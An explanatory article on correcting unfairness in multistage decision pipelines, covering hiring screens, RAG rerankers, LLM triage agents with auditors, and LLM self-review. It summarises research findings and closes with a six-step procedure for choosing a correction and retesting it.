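This can happen even if the hiring manager is unbiased. To fill half the shortlist with women from a smaller pool, the screen has to accept lower scores from them than from men. If the manager uses similar criteria to the screen, those women will tend to do worse with the manager too. The correction has its full effect on hiring only if the manager's scores are unrelated to the screen's, and it has no effect if the two rank everyone identically. The average correlation in the data was 0.43. In engineering and technical jobs, women's share of finalists reached only 36%.

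Both sets of scores came from models that predicted decisions from résumés, but real managers also learn about candidates in interviews. The real overlap may therefore be smaller, and the correction more durable, than the simulation suggests. Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend that a company choosing between two equally accurate screens pick the one that agrees less with its managers. In their model, this also improves the quality of hires because the two stages together provide more information.

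The opposite problem arises when two stages correct for the same disparity. Suppose 2,000 people from each group enter a two-stage pipeline. Stage 1 passes 40% of group A and 50% of group B, and stage 2 passes half of those remaining in each group, so 400 people from group A and 500 from group B get through. The vendor of stage 1 then changes its model to pass 50% of both groups. Meanwhile the employer, working from the old audit, raises group A's pass rate at stage 2 to 62.5%. Either change alone would have closed the gap, but together they let through 625 people from group A and 500 from group B.

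Informal corrections can cause the same problem. If judges already adjust for a biased recommendation, fixing the recommendation without telling them may create a disparity in the other direction.

One way to avoid both problems is to adjust a stage according to its effect on the final output. Park, Rong and colleagues did this in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) for a system that answers questions from documents. A retriever finds 30 documents, a reranker picks the best five, and a language model writes the answer. Each question asked which of two people, a man and a woman, fitted a description that applied to both.

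The system favoured men on some topics and women on others. Overall, its average gap was only 0.04 percentage points, but the typical gap within a topic was 1.75 points. Checking the reranker's choices would have been misleading. On eight of nine topics, its top five documents were more likely to include the woman's article than the man's, yet the system favoured the man on four.

Park and colleagues retrained the reranker separately for each topic, using the answers the language model gave when given each document. This cut the typical gap by 51% on one set of questions and 40% on another, without reducing accuracy. A single correction for all topics worked less well because some topics needed the opposite adjustment. The original gaps were small, so the method might not work as well on large ones. It also can't recover a document the retriever never found.

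### The cost of fairness at every stage

An operator could require every stage to be fair, or only the final result. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, compared the two for a company that wants to correct an existing series of tests before an expensive final interview. Their analysis assumes that:

- each applicant is either qualified or not, and the chance of passing a test depends only on that and on the applicant's group
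- the company knows these chances and can't change the tests
- the company may use group membership, and random selection, to decide who advances
- there is no fixed number of places.

They proved that requiring equal opportunity at every stage, instead of only at the end, doesn't reduce the best achievable *precision*, the share of interviewees who are qualified. But it can reduce *recall*, the share of qualified people who get an interview.

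One of their examples has two tests. Test 1 passes 75% of qualified people in group A and 50% in group B, and test 2 passes 50% and 75%, respectively. No unqualified person passes both. The table compares three policies for 1,000 qualified people from each group.

| Policy | After test 1 (A, B) | Interviewed (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Advance everyone who passes | 750, 500 | 375, 375 |
| Equalise the groups at each test | 500, 500 | 250, 250 |
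| Use only test 1 for group A and only test 2 for group B | 750, 1,000 | 750, 750 |

With no correction, the overall result is fair even though each test is unfair. Equalising each test means randomly rejecting a third of the people who passed from the group that did better on it. Each group loses 125 interviews as a result, and nobody benefits. The third policy doubles the number of interviews and still lets no unqualified person through, because it uses each test only on the group for which it is accurate.

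That policy openly treats the groups differently, which may be illegal. Since 1991, Title VII has barred US employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. An employer should therefore get legal advice before adopting any group-specific threshold, including one meant to balance a shortlist.

In *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019) showed that when tests are noisier for one group, a company that gives everyone the same number of tests and applies the same rule can't get the same outcomes for both groups. Blum and colleagues found that the best fair policy that doesn't use group membership sometimes can't use the tests either. Making a test more accurate is often a better remedy than changing the cut-off.

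If the number of places is fixed, fairness at every stage can also reduce precision, because the company can't respond by selecting fewer people. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, measured this on three standard datasets, which they split artificially into two stages. In the worst case, the best rule that was fair only at the end had 1.6 times the precision of the best rule that was fair at both stages. If the first filled 80 of 100 places with good candidates, the second would fill 50. (The paper calls this a 60% reduction, but it is 37.5%.)

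Requiring fairness only at the end usually led to a much smaller loss, particularly when the decision-maker knew people's group from the first stage. But the first stage's pass rates then sometimes differed between groups by as much as 60 percentage points. An operator might accept that gap in a preliminary ranking that nobody sees, but not when the first stage is an arrest.

Emelianov and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows exactly how people's characteristics relate to their quality. Real operators have to learn this from records of past decisions, which may be biased. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-Stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (Jia et al., 2024) presents a method for learning simple selection rules from such records. In tests on adapted public datasets, the method improved precision by up to 11.6% and reduced unfairness by up to 38% compared with the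 existing policy.

### What a reviewer sees

The other response is to leave the stages alone and check their decisions. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, tested this in a simulated disaster ward where patients compete for a few beds. Each patient had a twin with the same medical condition and story who differed in nationality, religion, body type, or a proxy for such an attribute, like phone brand. A pair counted as biased if the twins had different outcomes.

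In one version, GPT-4o-mini assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision in a single call. In the other, nine agents running on the same model shared the work, with four assessing patients, three allocating beds and two auditing decisions. Arslan also varied the number of beds, how fast patients arrived and how many decisions the auditors could review at each time step. The experiment had 192 runs and 2,304 pairs, half for each version.

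The single agent produced 79 biased pairs (6.9%) and the nine agents produced 70 (6.1%). This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 1.2 percentage points more bias with nine agents to 2.8 points less. The versions did differ in what they flagged, with the single agent flagging fewer than 1% of its own decisions.

The separate auditors' workload affected how much they noticed. Their *coverage* is the share of cases they examined, and their *judgment* is the share of biased pairs they flagged among those they examined. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

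| | Unlimited reviews | One review per step, in order of arrival | One review per step, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased pairs | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Examined (coverage) | 38 (100%) | 21 (65.6%) | 22 (91.7%) |
| Flagged, of those examined (judgment) | 31 (81.6%) | 18 (85.7%) | 19 (86.4%) |
| Never noticed | 7 (18.4%) | 14 (43.8%) | 5 (20.8%) |

Overloaded auditors missed more bias because they examined fewer cases, but their judgment on those cases did not get worse. Arslan then moved the riskiest decisions, those that denied treatment or whose written reasons named a protected attribute, to the front of the queue. Coverage recovered to 91.7% with no extra capacity.

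The improvement in coverage is statistically significant, but the numbers are small and come from one model released in 2024. With 21 examined pairs, the overloaded auditors' true judgment could be from about 65% to 95%, so it may have declined after all. The drop in unnoticed bias from 43.8% to 20.8% is not statistically significant. The order of review shouldn't affect how often bias occurs, but the number of biased pairs fell from 32 to 24 when Arslan reran the same cases with the new queue, which gives an idea of how much these figures can vary by chance.

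Arslan also doesn't report how many flags were false alarms, so it is unclear how selective the auditors were. They flagged between 7% and 62% of decisions, depending on which of five policies they were checking, and an auditor that flags most decisions will flag most of the biased ones too.

### Noticing a fault and repairing it

The pairs that Arslan's auditors flagged still count as biased, because the twins still had different outcomes. A reviewer reduces harm only if someone replaces the decision with a better one.

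*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied this second step using maths and science questions. Language models either reviewed their own answers or debated with copies of themselves. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the answers that models changed were wrong after the change.

This doesn't mean that most changes did damage, since many replaced one wrong answer with another. On a competition-level maths test, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 37% to 45% over the debate. A small Llama model had a figure of 94% on easier questions, and its accuracy fell from 42% to 33%. Nilayam and colleagues also count every changed answer as a detected fault, even if the model merely recalculated. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to biased decisions, which rarely have an answer key, but the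 distinction between noticing and repairing does carry over:

share of biased decisions repaired = coverage × judgment × share of flagged decisions that someone repairs

Suppose 60 of 1,000 decisions are biased, the reviewer has the coverage and judgment of Arslan's overloaded auditors, and half of the flagged decisions are repaired properly. That fixes about 17 of the 60. If the reviewer also spoils 2% of the fair decisions it examines, it adds about 12 new errors, leaving 55 bad decisions, a net reduction of only five. A monthly report counting the problems the reviewer flagged would greatly overstate that improvement.

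Repair can work well when the reviewer has a clear standard to check against. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 write programs for 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit. They counted a program as biased if it gave different results for people who differed only in an attribute such as race, age or employment status. One agent listed the attributes each task needed, a reviewer checked the program against the list, and a repairer rewrote it. Over three rounds, the number of biased programs fell from 166 to 58.

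Of those 58 programs, 57 treated people differently by employment status. The number with that bias had fallen only from 76, and just one of those repairs came in the last round. More rounds with the same reviewer won't do much to fix a bias it can't detect. A check with its own source of information, like the statistical model that Wu and colleagues placed alongside their agents, is less likely to miss the same bias.

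A general instruction to be fair did not substitute for a specific standard. When Rabbi and colleagues told every agent in a separate pipeline to consider fairness, the share of biased programs rose from 24% to 31%. They ran each version only once, so the increase could be chance. The share rose more, from 21% to 37%, when they took a version without a tester and also removed the agent that wrote the requirements before coding began. This suggests that it is worth deciding early what a decision may depend on.

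### Choosing a response and retesting

An operator can choose between the two responses, and check the result, in six steps.

1. Rerun the pipeline with each stage replaced in turn. If one stage accounts for most of the gap and the operator can change it, correct that stage. A reviewer makes more sense when errors are scattered across stages, or when the fault is in a vendor's model that the operator can't change.
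2. Count how many members of the disadvantaged group reach the stage. If there are too few left to close the gap, the correction has to come earlier. For the same reason, a reviewer in a hiring pipeline needs to see the applications that early stages rejected.
3. Ask whoever runs the other stages whether they already compensate for the disparity, formally or not, and agree which corrections will stay. Then calculate the end-to-end ratio that the change should produce.
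4. If the choice is a reviewer, plan its capacity for the busiest period and decide who must act on a flag. Put the riskiest cases first. In a pipeline that hands out burdens, these are the people it is about to flag or detain. Add a random sample of the other cases, or nobody will find out what the risk rule misses. Paired cases slipped into the queue can measure the reviewer's judgment.
5. Run the old and new versions on the same cases, from entry to final outcome, starting each from a clean state. Comparing this year's applicants with last year's is much weaker evidence, because the applicants may have changed as well as the pipeline.
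6. Compare the new end-to-end ratio with the one calculated in step 3, and look at each group's pass rate in case the change closed the gap by rejecting more people. If the ratio moved less than expected, look for a later stage that is undoing the correction. If it moved too far, look for one that is correcting the same disparity again.
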